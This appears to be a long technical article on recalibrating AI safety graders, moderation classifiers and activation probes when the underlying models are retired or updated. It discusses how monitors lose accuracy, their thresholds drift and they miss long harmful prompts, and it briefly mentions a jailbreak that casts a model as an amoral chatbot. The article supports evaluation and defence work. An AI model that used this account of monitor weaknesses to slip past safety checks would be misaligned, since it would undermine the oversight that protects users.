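
| Test and scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Change |
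|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 55.4 | 50.0 | −5.4 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 55.8 | 54.5 | −1.3 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 59.8 | 61.2 | +1.4 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 55.7 | 60.8 | +5.1 |

The adjusted and unadjusted scores are based on the same answers. GPT-6 Luna's answers on HealthBench are about 35% shorter, so they cover fewer of the checklist's details, and the unadjusted score falls four times as much as the adjusted one. A grader that even slightly favours long answers would have a similar effect, and its users might never know about the bias.

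Following OpenAI's replacement advice also risks leaving a model to grade its own answers. A company might use GPT-4.1, a larger model, to grade the answers of a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI will retire both models on 14 January and recommends replacing each with GPT-6 Luna. If the company does so and Luna misclassifies a harmful answer as harmless, Luna may both write that answer and pass it.

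### Scoring the same answers with both graders

The remedy is to take one stored set of answers, score it with the old grader and the new one, and publish how often they disagree. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers from a GPT-4o mini chatbot:

| | New grader marks it safe | New grader marks it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old grader marked it safe** | 940 | 35 |
| **Old grader marked it unsafe** | 5 | 20 |

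The old grader puts the unsafe rate at 2.5% and the new one at 5.5%. They agree on 96% of the answers, which sounds reassuring, but most answers are plainly safe and any two graders would agree on those. Of the 60 answers that at least one grader marked unsafe, they agree on only 20. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader marks answers unsafe. Here p_o is 0.96 and p_e is about 0.923, so κ is about 0.48. On this scale 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

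Suppose the new grader marks 4.5% of the replacement chatbot's answers as unsafe. The chatbot looks almost twice as bad as GPT-4o mini when compared with the old baseline of 2.5%, but slightly better when compared with the rescored baseline of 5.5%. With 1,000 answers, though, a gap of one percentage point could be chance.

People should then read the 40 answers on which the graders disagree, which takes an afternoon at most. If most of the 35 in the top right cell are unsafe, the old grader was missing them and the old baseline made the model look safer than it was. If most are harmless, the new grader is too strict, and the team should correct its instructions before using it. People should also read a sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because both graders can be wrong in the same way.

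If people check enough answers, a team can estimate s and f and then calculate the true rate with u = (m − f) ÷ (s − f). When failures are rare, a small error in f can noticeably change the result. In the earlier example, the new grader's measured rate of 4.8% gives a true rate of 2% if f is 3%, but about 2.5% if f is 2.5%.

The old grader should also score the replacement's answers, because the two graders' scores may differ more for one model's style than for another's. A strict grader might mark down GPT-4o mini's long explanations but not Luna's shorter ones. If the old grader runs on GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1, the team therefore has to collect the replacement's answers before 14 January, even if the chatbot isn't due to change until later.

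## OpenAI's text-moderation models and the retirement of a safety classifier

A company that doesn't want to train its own classifier can use one from OpenAI, which has offered them since 2022 through its free Moderation API. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for each of several kinds of harm. Unlike a probe, it needs only the message's text, so a company can keep using it when the chatbot's model changes, although OpenAI retires these classifiers too.

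On 28 April 2025 OpenAI told developers that it would retire its text-moderation models, and it shut them down on 27 October. It recommended omni-moderation as the replacement. The shutdown covered the snapshot text-moderation-007 and both aliases, so developers could no longer use the old classifier under any of its names. Omni-moderation had been available since September 2024, which gave developers 13 months to compare the two.

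Some developers may not have known which classifier they were using. When omni-moderation launched, OpenAI's API reference described it as the default. But according to a reply to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a developer who left out the model name got the old classifier's scores.

### What changed

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes two new harm categories, which raised the total from 11 to 13. "Illicit" covers advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift, and "illicit/violent" covers the same for wrongdoing that involves violence. The API also returns an overall flag for each message, so a company that acts on this flag could start blocking messages for which the old classifier had no category. The extra blocking may suit a homework app but would be unwelcome on a forum for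 crime novelists.

The old classifier read only text. The new one also scores images, but only in six of its 13 categories, covering violence, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI explains in its current guide that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in the other seven. A hateful cartoon with no caption would therefore score 0 for hate, and a team that didn't know the rule would record it as safe.

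OpenAI also reported better results in 98% of the 40 languages it tested, including a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu. It measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well the scores separate harmful from harmless messages across all possible thresholds. AUPRC doesn't show what happens at the one threshold a company uses. If a company flagged almost nothing in Telugu before, it could now send its moderators far more messages at the same threshold.

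Accuracy varies widely between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment, based on tests from September 2024. OpenAI gives no matching figures for the old classifier, so a company can't tell from these figures whether threat detection improved.

### Why a threshold cannot be copied

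OpenAI designed the new scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 should violate its policy. It had not designed the old scores to match probabilities this closely, so the two scales differ. The developer who noticed the wrong default also ran one message through both:

| Category | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
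| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the new classifier would flag this message for harassment, while at 0.4, only the old one would flag it for graphic violence. This is only one message, but it shows that adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't convert the old thresholds.

When OpenAI launched omni-moderation, it told developers that their thresholds should work "very similarly" on later models. But in its current guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide's advice is better, because scores calibrated on OpenAI's test messages may not be calibrated on a company's own messages or match the company's rules.

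Portkey, a company that sells tools for managing AI requests, compared the two classifiers on three sets of 1,000 texts. Portkey's *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI* reports how often they disagreed:

| Texts | Disagreements | Only the new one flagged | Only the old one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 47 | 36 | 11 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 154 | 132 | 22 |
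| Multilingual | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The new classifier caught a larger share of harmful texts (higher recall) than the old one, but a smaller share of the texts it flagged were harmful (lower precision). On the multilingual set, recall rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, so the new classifier still missed about three-quarters of the harmful texts.

The difference nearly disappears when each classifier uses its own best threshold. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared the two on AI-written texts that people had labelled as hateful or not. For each classifier, they tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall.

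| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-moderation | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.838 |
| omni-moderation | 0.823 | 0.854 | 0.838 |

The old classifier's precision and recall actually imply an F1 of 0.846, but the two models' scores are still less than a point apart. Portkey used different texts, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the extra sensitivity that Portkey found may come from where the thresholds are set, not from a better ability to recognise harm. Becker and colleagues also found that omni-moderation's F1 falls steeply when the threshold is above or below its best value.

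OpenAI had shut down the old classifier before this study appeared. The researchers probably relied on scores saved earlier, since they report no result for text-moderation on human-written posts.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and keeps its threshold of 0.5 when it changes classifiers. The old classifier catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, while the new one catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.3%.

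| | Old classifier at 0.5 | New classifier at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 297 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 72.9% |

Precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 990) for the old classifier and 800 ÷ (800 + 297) for the new one. Moderators would probably welcome the change, because their queue shrinks from 1,890 messages to 1,097 and far fewer of them are false alarms. But the number of missed harmful messages has doubled, and moderators can't see this because the queue contains only flagged messages.

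A real case followed the same pattern. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as moderators for Reddit communities, using the same prompts and comments. It found that median precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83 with the newer version, while median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40.

### Choosing a new threshold

To choose a new threshold, the company runs the new classifier once on messages that people have labelled, saves the scores, and counts the errors at each possible threshold. Continuing the illustration, suppose the new classifier gives these results:

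| Threshold | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 297 | 72.9% |
| 0.4 | 860 | 140 | 495 | 63.5% |
| 0.3 | 900 | 100 | 693 | 56.5% |
| 0.2 | 940 | 60 | 1,584 | 37.2% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the new classifier misses 100 harmful messages, as the old one did, but wrongly flags 693 harmless ones instead of 990. The company gets fewer false flags without missing more harmful messages only if it moves the threshold.

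Matching the old number of misses is a sensible starting point, but the old threshold may have been a poor choice too. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 catches 40 more harmful messages but also raises 891 more false alarms, or about 22 for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if the messages are threats of suicide and a person reviews each flag, but probably not if they are mild insults and the software deletes whatever it flags. The company should therefore set a separate threshold for each category.

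The labelled messages should include harmful ones that the old classifier missed, so the company can't take them only from its moderation queue. A random sample avoids this problem but contains few harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, 10,000 labels yield about 100 harmful examples, and a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Labelling extra messages with high scores gives more harmful examples, but the company must then reweight the results to match its normal mix of messages.

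Precision depends on that mix. With u as the harmful share of messages, and s and f as the catch and false-alarm rates from the grader formula,

precision = u × s ÷ (u × s + (1 − u) × f).

At a threshold of 0.5, the new classifier would have a precision of 99.6% on a test set that is half harmful, compared with 72.9% on the company's real messages.

People should provide the labels where possible. Becker and colleagues also built a larger data set and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini label it. Omni-moderation came first on every measure on this data set, and the researchers suspect this was because OpenAI had made both models.

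Even with good labels, the threshold with the best overall score can work very badly for one group. With the thresholds that Becker and colleagues chose to maximise F1, Google's Perspective classifier correctly flagged 87 texts as hate speech against gay people but wrongly flagged 508 others. A typical wrongly flagged text said that gay people are awesome. The researchers attributed the problem to their own thresholds because it did not appear in the original study's results.

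### Running both classifiers side by side

OpenAI now advises developers to run representative requests through both the old and new models before switching. For a classifier, the company can send every live message to both for a few weeks, let only the old one decide what to block, and save both sets of scores.

In the illustration, at a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers might catch the same 750 harmful messages. The old one alone would catch another 150, and the new one alone another 50. Moderators should first read the messages that only the old classifier flags, because these include the harmful messages that the old one caught and the new one misses.

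Both classifiers miss the remaining 50 harmful messages, so comparing their results won't reveal them. They are among about 98,000 messages that neither classifier flags, and a random sample of 2,000 of those would contain about one. Reviewers will usually find more by reading messages that score just below the threshold.

After the switch, the company should call the dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, instead of the alias omni-moderation-latest.

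### Google's Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the Perspective API in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason. OpenAI named a replacement for its classifier, but Jigsaw offers no direct migration support and says only that "various tools" exist. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February, so researchers who had never used Perspective could not sign up after that to collect scores.

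The closure affects ordinary websites as well as researchers. The forum software maker Discourse had a Perspective plug-in that let administrators set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for sending posts to moderators. Discourse staff have advised administrators to migrate, and they will have to set both thresholds again.

Perspective's scores are particularly hard to carry over. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a data set that was half toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that data set, it would mean a chance of only about 2% on a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, because the odds of 7 to 3 would shrink by a factor of 99.

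Jigsaw also retrained the model without always telling users, who had no way to keep an earlier version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether language models write toxic continuations. The dataset's creators had scored the texts with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023, with the same threshold of 0.5.

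The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%. The texts were identical, so the change came from the classifier.

The updates also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 models and kept each one's toxicity score from the time of its test. In April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models and the ranking changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its answers had not changed.

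The researchers also rescored the output of a recent method for making models less toxic. Its measured toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that explained the drop. Anyone who compared a new method's fresh scores with an older method's published scores could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement by the new method.

They recommend recording the date of every score and keeping a fixed control set of texts. A team would rescore the control set whenever it adds a model, and rescore everything if the control scores have changed. A company can do the same with a few hundred saved messages. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also recommends continuously monitoring thresholds and each category's sensitivity.

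After 31 December, nobody outside Google will be able to rescore text with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and compare the scores. Researchers can't use the archive to correct older results, because it doesn't contain the scores that earlier versions of Perspective would have given. Companies that want a similar record for their own messages have to collect it by 31 December.

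Hartmann and colleagues don't consider OpenAI's classifier a suitable successor, partly because OpenAI can change the model behind omni-moderation-latest. Using the dated snapshot partly avoids this problem, but only for as long as OpenAI serves it.

### Llama Guard and other downloadable classifiers

A downloaded classifier, like any open model, has no shutdown date. Meta has released four main versions of Llama Guard, a language model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe and identifies the category of harm. Mozilla.ai still supports version 3 in its software and deliberately leaves out version 4, according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*.

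Meta has changed the categories, though, so keeping the weights doesn't make the results comparable. The table draws on the lists in *R-Judge* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*.

| Version | Categories | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 6 | Violence and hate share a category, while guns and drugs each have their own |
| Llama Guard 2 | 11 | Hate gets its own category, guns and drugs lose theirs, and privacy and specialised advice are among the additions |
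| Llama Guard 3 | 14 | Defamation, elections and abuse of code-running tools are new |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Same list as version 3 |

In version 4, drug crimes fall under "non-violent crimes", along with fraud, theft and hacking. A forum that had tracked drug-related flags since version 1 could no longer count them separately. Its total number of flags could also rise because of the new categories, even if its users behaved as before. To compare totals fairly, the forum would have to count only the kinds of harm that both versions cover.

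Llama Guard reads its list of categories from the prompt, so a team can give a new version the old list. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that in one early test, the first version scored close to OpenAI's own classifier on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's categories in its prompt and no extra training. But Meta trained each later version on that version's own list, so the team still has to check the results on labelled messages. As with a system prompt, the team should save the exact wording of the list with its baseline.

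Thresholds need resetting here too. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can use the probability of the first word fragment in the classifier's reply as a score, and that probability can differ between versions. On Meta's own tests, version 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers in English, 4 percentage points more than version 3, and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, 3 points fewer. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe answers, 2 points fewer than version 3. A company that moderates in German could test both versions on its own messages and keep version 3 if that version does better.

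## Classifiers that read a model's internal activity

The classifiers from OpenAI, Jigsaw and Meta work on text alone. Probes use the internal activity of the chatbot's model, so they are harder to reuse when that model changes. Anthropic and Google both use probes to help block dangerous requests, because a probe adds almost no computation to an answer. API customers can't build their own, but a provider's probe still affects which of their requests are blocked.

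### How a probe works

Before a language model writes anything, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text it is given. Researchers often use the list for the last token, or an average over several tokens, as a summary of the whole text. This summary, called an embedding, has between about 900 and 5,000 numbers in most of the studies below.

To build a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts through the model, saves their embeddings and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier learns one weight for each position in the embedding, plus an offset. For an embedding z, weights w and offset b, the rule is

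flag the text if w·z + b > 0,

where w·z means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression, a standard way to find the weights, also converts the score s = w·z + b into a probability of harm, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). A score of 0 corresponds to 50%.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and a probe had learned the weights 2 and −1 and the offset −0.5. A threat with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the probe would flag it. If the next model stored the same two numbers in the opposite order, the threat's embedding would be (0.6, 0.8). It would score 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the probe would miss it. The new model would represent the threat just as clearly, but the probe would apply its weights to the wrong numbers.

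Nothing in training makes two separately trained models store the same information in the same positions. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. They trained probes on one model to predict answers to trivia questions, then applied them to the other model, where they did no better than chance. If the new model has longer embeddings than the old one, the old probes' weights don't fit. Old probes are more likely to work when a developer makes the new model by training the old one further, because the new model starts with the old one's arrangement.

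### A simulated collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to a classifier when the model that supplies its embeddings changes. They used 10,000 comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site reader comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. They computed embeddings with two Qwen models, a 0.6-billion-parameter base model and a 4-billion-parameter model also trained to follow instructions. After scaling every embedding to length 1, they trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments and kept 2,000 for testing.

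They then kept the classifier fixed and distorted the test embeddings by increasing amounts, a distortion they call drift. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Without drift, the classifier's ROC-AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At the first step, a drift of σ = 0.028, it fell to 0.4975, no better than chance, and stayed near 0.5 as the drift grew. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored only mean confidence could have missed the failure. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

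Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers with every model update. The advice is sensible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it because they created the drift artificially instead of comparing two real versions of a model. They list the size of drift in real updates as an open question.

### How large the simulated drift was

The equations in Sahoo and colleagues' appendix imply that their main kind of drift turns the embedding by about 31° when σ is 0.02, not by about 1° as they state. If a 1° turn were enough to break a probe, almost any update could break one. They add independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the embedding's 896 positions. The noise has a total length of about σ × √896, which is 0.6 when σ is 0.02. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns an embedding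 of length 1 by about arctan(0.6), or 31°.

| σ | Reported ROC-AUC | Turn if σ were the total length of the noise | Turn from the published equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Less than 5% below the start | 0.6° | 17° |
| 0.02 | Near chance | 1.1° | 31° |
| 0.028 | 0.4975 | 1.6° | 40° |
| 0.10 | 0.50–0.52 | 5.7° | 72° |

The team's explanation of the collapse also uses the larger figure. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and say this is close to the level where classification falls to chance. At that ratio, a typical score of 1 has noise of about 0.6, which would reverse about 5% of such decisions, far below the 50% error rate of random guessing. The collapse may still be real, because the classifier rescales each position by how much it varies between comments, which can magnify the noise. But if the code follows the equations, the experiment shows that a classifier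 fails after a turn of 31° in a different random direction for each comment, which is little evidence about the effect of a 1° turn.

The researchers also tried adding one fixed shift v to every embedding. This changes each score to

w·(z + σv) + b = (w·z + b) + σ(w·v).

The last term is the same for every comment, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order, which is all that ROC-AUC depends on. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 disturbs the order slightly, but at the largest drift in the main experiment, 0.15, their lengths before scaling typically differ by only about half a percent. ROC-AUC should therefore hardly change, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it fell to between about 0.46 and 0.52 for every kind of drift. The published equation and result are inconsistent, so either the code does something different from the equation, or the equation or the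 result is wrong.

If a fixed shift moved every score above 0, the classifier would flag everything, and its accuracy on the balanced test would fall to 50%. Setting a new threshold would fix this without retraining.

Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic comments are about 20% harder to separate from harmless ones in instruction-tuned models. Their two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show which mattered. In a study that compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size, freshly trained probes did slightly better on all four instruction-tuned models.

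### What real updates do

That study, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), used four open base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, its developer's chat model and a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer program and killing a person.

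The probes had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. On the successors, ROC-AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On a separate set of prompts that Tsatsos had not used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

These probes kept working even though the embeddings had moved a long way. For each base model and its reasoning model, embeddings of the same prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96, or angles of about 16° to 38° between them. The simulated noise at σ = 0.02 rotated embeddings by a similar angle but reduced a classifier to chance accuracy. This is probably because real training moves similar texts in similar ways, while random noise moves each one separately. A probe's score also changes only when an embedding moves along the probe's weights.

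A turn of about 1° occurs in practice. Tsatsos measured a cosine of 0.9998 or more for versions of these models trained further by reinforcement learning alone. He left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after further training.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage. He trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, then applied 12 kinds of routine update. Some quantised the model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. The rest fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, or QLoRA, which trains the adapter on a quantised model.

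| Update | Median change in ROC-AUC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Based on these results, an operator who only compresses a model only needs to spot-check its probes, but one who fine-tunes it should test them all. The percentages could be quite different for other models, because Duan's 2,520 cases come from only two models and the same vulnerable probes tended to fail after each kind of fine-tuning.

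How much a probe degraded depended almost as much on its task as on the update. Across all updates, probes for personal data lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes for harmful requests and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. The personal-data probes may have degraded most partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to handle personal data differently.

The low figure for XSTest fits Tsatsos's results, but Bakker and Louizos's results are less reassuring. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, and ordinary XSTest probes lost between 5 and 10 points of ROC-AUC (on a scale of 100). One difference is that Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over six layers, including weaker ones. This may not explain the whole gap. An operator therefore can't infer from the name of a test set, or from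 the angle between two models, that a probe still works.

In all three experiments, the updated model was derived from the probe's original model. Replacing a retired model may be a much bigger change. An earlier Anthropic study, which Tsatsos cites, found that probes for deliberately planted bad behaviour worked across models that shared a base model, but not across models with different base models.

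### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

A probe's old threshold can become worse at separating harmful texts from harmless ones even when its ROC-AUC is stable. Tsatsos kept each probe's default threshold and tested it on requests that sound harmful but aren't. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these requests on the base models, depending on the model, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Users of a reasoning model would have had many more harmless requests blocked, although ROC-AUC had hardly changed.

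The loss can also mean that probes miss more harmful requests. In Duan's results, ROC-AUC for the harmful-request probes fell by a median of only 0.024. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. At that rate, a service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a week would miss 100 more of them each week.

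*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore recommends testing a probe after every update at the threshold the product will use. One quick repair is to choose a new threshold that flags the same share of harmless messages as the old one did. This needs no harmful examples, but it works only if the harmless messages come from the same population the operator used to validate the old threshold. A threshold tuned on casual chat could block far too many harmless messages on a site for nurses.

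The sample also has to be large. To allow one false alarm in 1,000, an operator could score 10,000 harmless messages with the new model and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. A count of ten has a margin of error of about six, so the true rate could easily be 0.04% or 0.16%. With 100,000 messages, the margin shrinks to about a fifth of the rate. Even then, the operator has matched only the false-alarm rate and needs labelled harmful messages to find out what the probe misses.

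### Retraining, realigning or starting from shared reference texts

Retraining the probe is the simplest repair. The operator runs the same labelled texts through the new model and fits new probe weights. Tsatsos trained each probe on only 450 prompts. In Duan's tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that the updated models still held the information the probes needed.

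An operator who no longer has the labels can try realignment. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, then fitted a matrix A that converts new embeddings back into the old arrangement. The old probe then uses the rule

flag the text if w·(Az′) + b > 0,

where z′ is the new model's embedding. Of 216 cases that Duan examined, 111 needed a repair, and realignment was enough for all of them. He set a low bar, since recovering half of the lost ROC-AUC counted as a success, but the typical repair was much better than that. Probes for personal data returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

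Realignment needs embeddings from both models for the same texts. Someone running an open model can produce them at any time if they keep the old weights. Otherwise they need to save a good set of embeddings before deleting the old model.

For models that don't share a base model, Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to several hundred fixed reference texts. If the first reference text is a recipe, the first number measures how far the new text is from that recipe, whichever model computes it. So a probe trained on these angles can run on a model with a different number of layers or longer embeddings.

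They tested this with probes that predict whether Llama Guard 3 would call an answer unsafe. On the BeaverTails prompts, ROC-AUC was 94.9 on the original model and 86.4 on a different one. On the Toxic-chat prompts, it was 87.5 and 83.6, respectively. The method did worse on some models from other families. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the BeaverTails ROC-AUC was only 57.5, though this estimate is rough because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers.

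The angles were also more stable after fine-tuning. In the refusal experiment where ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points, probes that used angles over several layers lost about 3 to 4 on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 1 or less on the 7-billion-parameter one. Angle-based probes could be useful on the first day after a switch, before anyone has retrained the ordinary probe, but they don't look reliable enough to use permanently.

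Smaller models show a similar pattern. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports moving probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Most worked reasonably well, but those that classified computer code or identified languages needed retraining. Anyone who moves a set of probes therefore has to test each one.

A probe also needs to do better than a text-only classifier, since the text classifier needs no repair when the model changes. Tsatsos compared his probes with a simple classifier based on short strings of letters. The probes' ROC-AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but on the separate set of prompts the lead was as small as 0.03 for one model. With a lead that small, an operator who changes models often might be better off without the probe.

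### Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. It combines activations from all the model's layers and smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45.

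Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the real service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 would go to the classifier and five would be refused. Using a probe for the first check keeps the amount of computation low. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

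The probe in this system uses activations from Sonnet 4.5 because that is the model it guards. For earlier experiments, the researchers trained one on Sonnet 4. Anthropic therefore appears to build a new probe for each model, and most of the material for it carries over. The team trained the Sonnet 4 probe on about a quarter of their labelled exchanges and found that using more did not help. They also set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. This rule can stay the same from model to model even though the threshold changes.

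The text classifier is itself a small model. Anthropic built an earlier version on Haiku 3.5, and moving to Haiku 4.5, along with other optimisations, cut the classifier's cost to about a third of what it had been. Anthropic can keep running an old Haiku model in its filters after retiring it, but its customers can't keep using it.

Google DeepMind also trains its probes on the model they will monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in its products. When the probe is unsure, a language model makes the decision. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of requests, the combination made slightly fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error are wide.

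Their results show that a probe can fail even when the model stays the same. A linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short harmful prompts but 99% of very long ones. Training a more complex design on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much, a large expense to repeat for every new model. The team instead chose a design that picks out the most suspicious short stretch of a prompt. It missed 3% of the long harmful prompts after training only on short ones. A replacement model that accepts longer inputs could expose the same weakness in a probe that had worked well.

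Kramár and colleagues also found that probes with the same design and training data can differ noticeably, because training starts from random weights. A retrained probe can therefore make different mistakes from the old one even if its average score is the same. They trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on a validation set. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing the threshold, because nearly all requests are harmless.

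It is less clear whether either company retrains its probes after minor updates to a model. Customers can't check, because they have no access to the probes. If Google had a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could not assume that the probe's weights would work on 3.5 Flash-Lite, which now answers requests sent to 2.5 Flash. A customer who finds more requests blocked after such a switch can't easily tell whether the model, the probe or the threshold is the cause.

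## Experiments that give old and new models the same tests

A new model is often safer than the one it replaces, but not always. Since 2023, researchers have given successive versions of the same model identical tests, and in some pairs the newer version did clearly worse. Anthropic's and Google's own comparisons also show gains and losses, but each company chose its own tests. Outside researchers have less reason to pick tests that make a model look good, though most of them study large models.

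### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In an early and well-known comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that a safe model should not answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. They then repeated the questions with a popular jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot.

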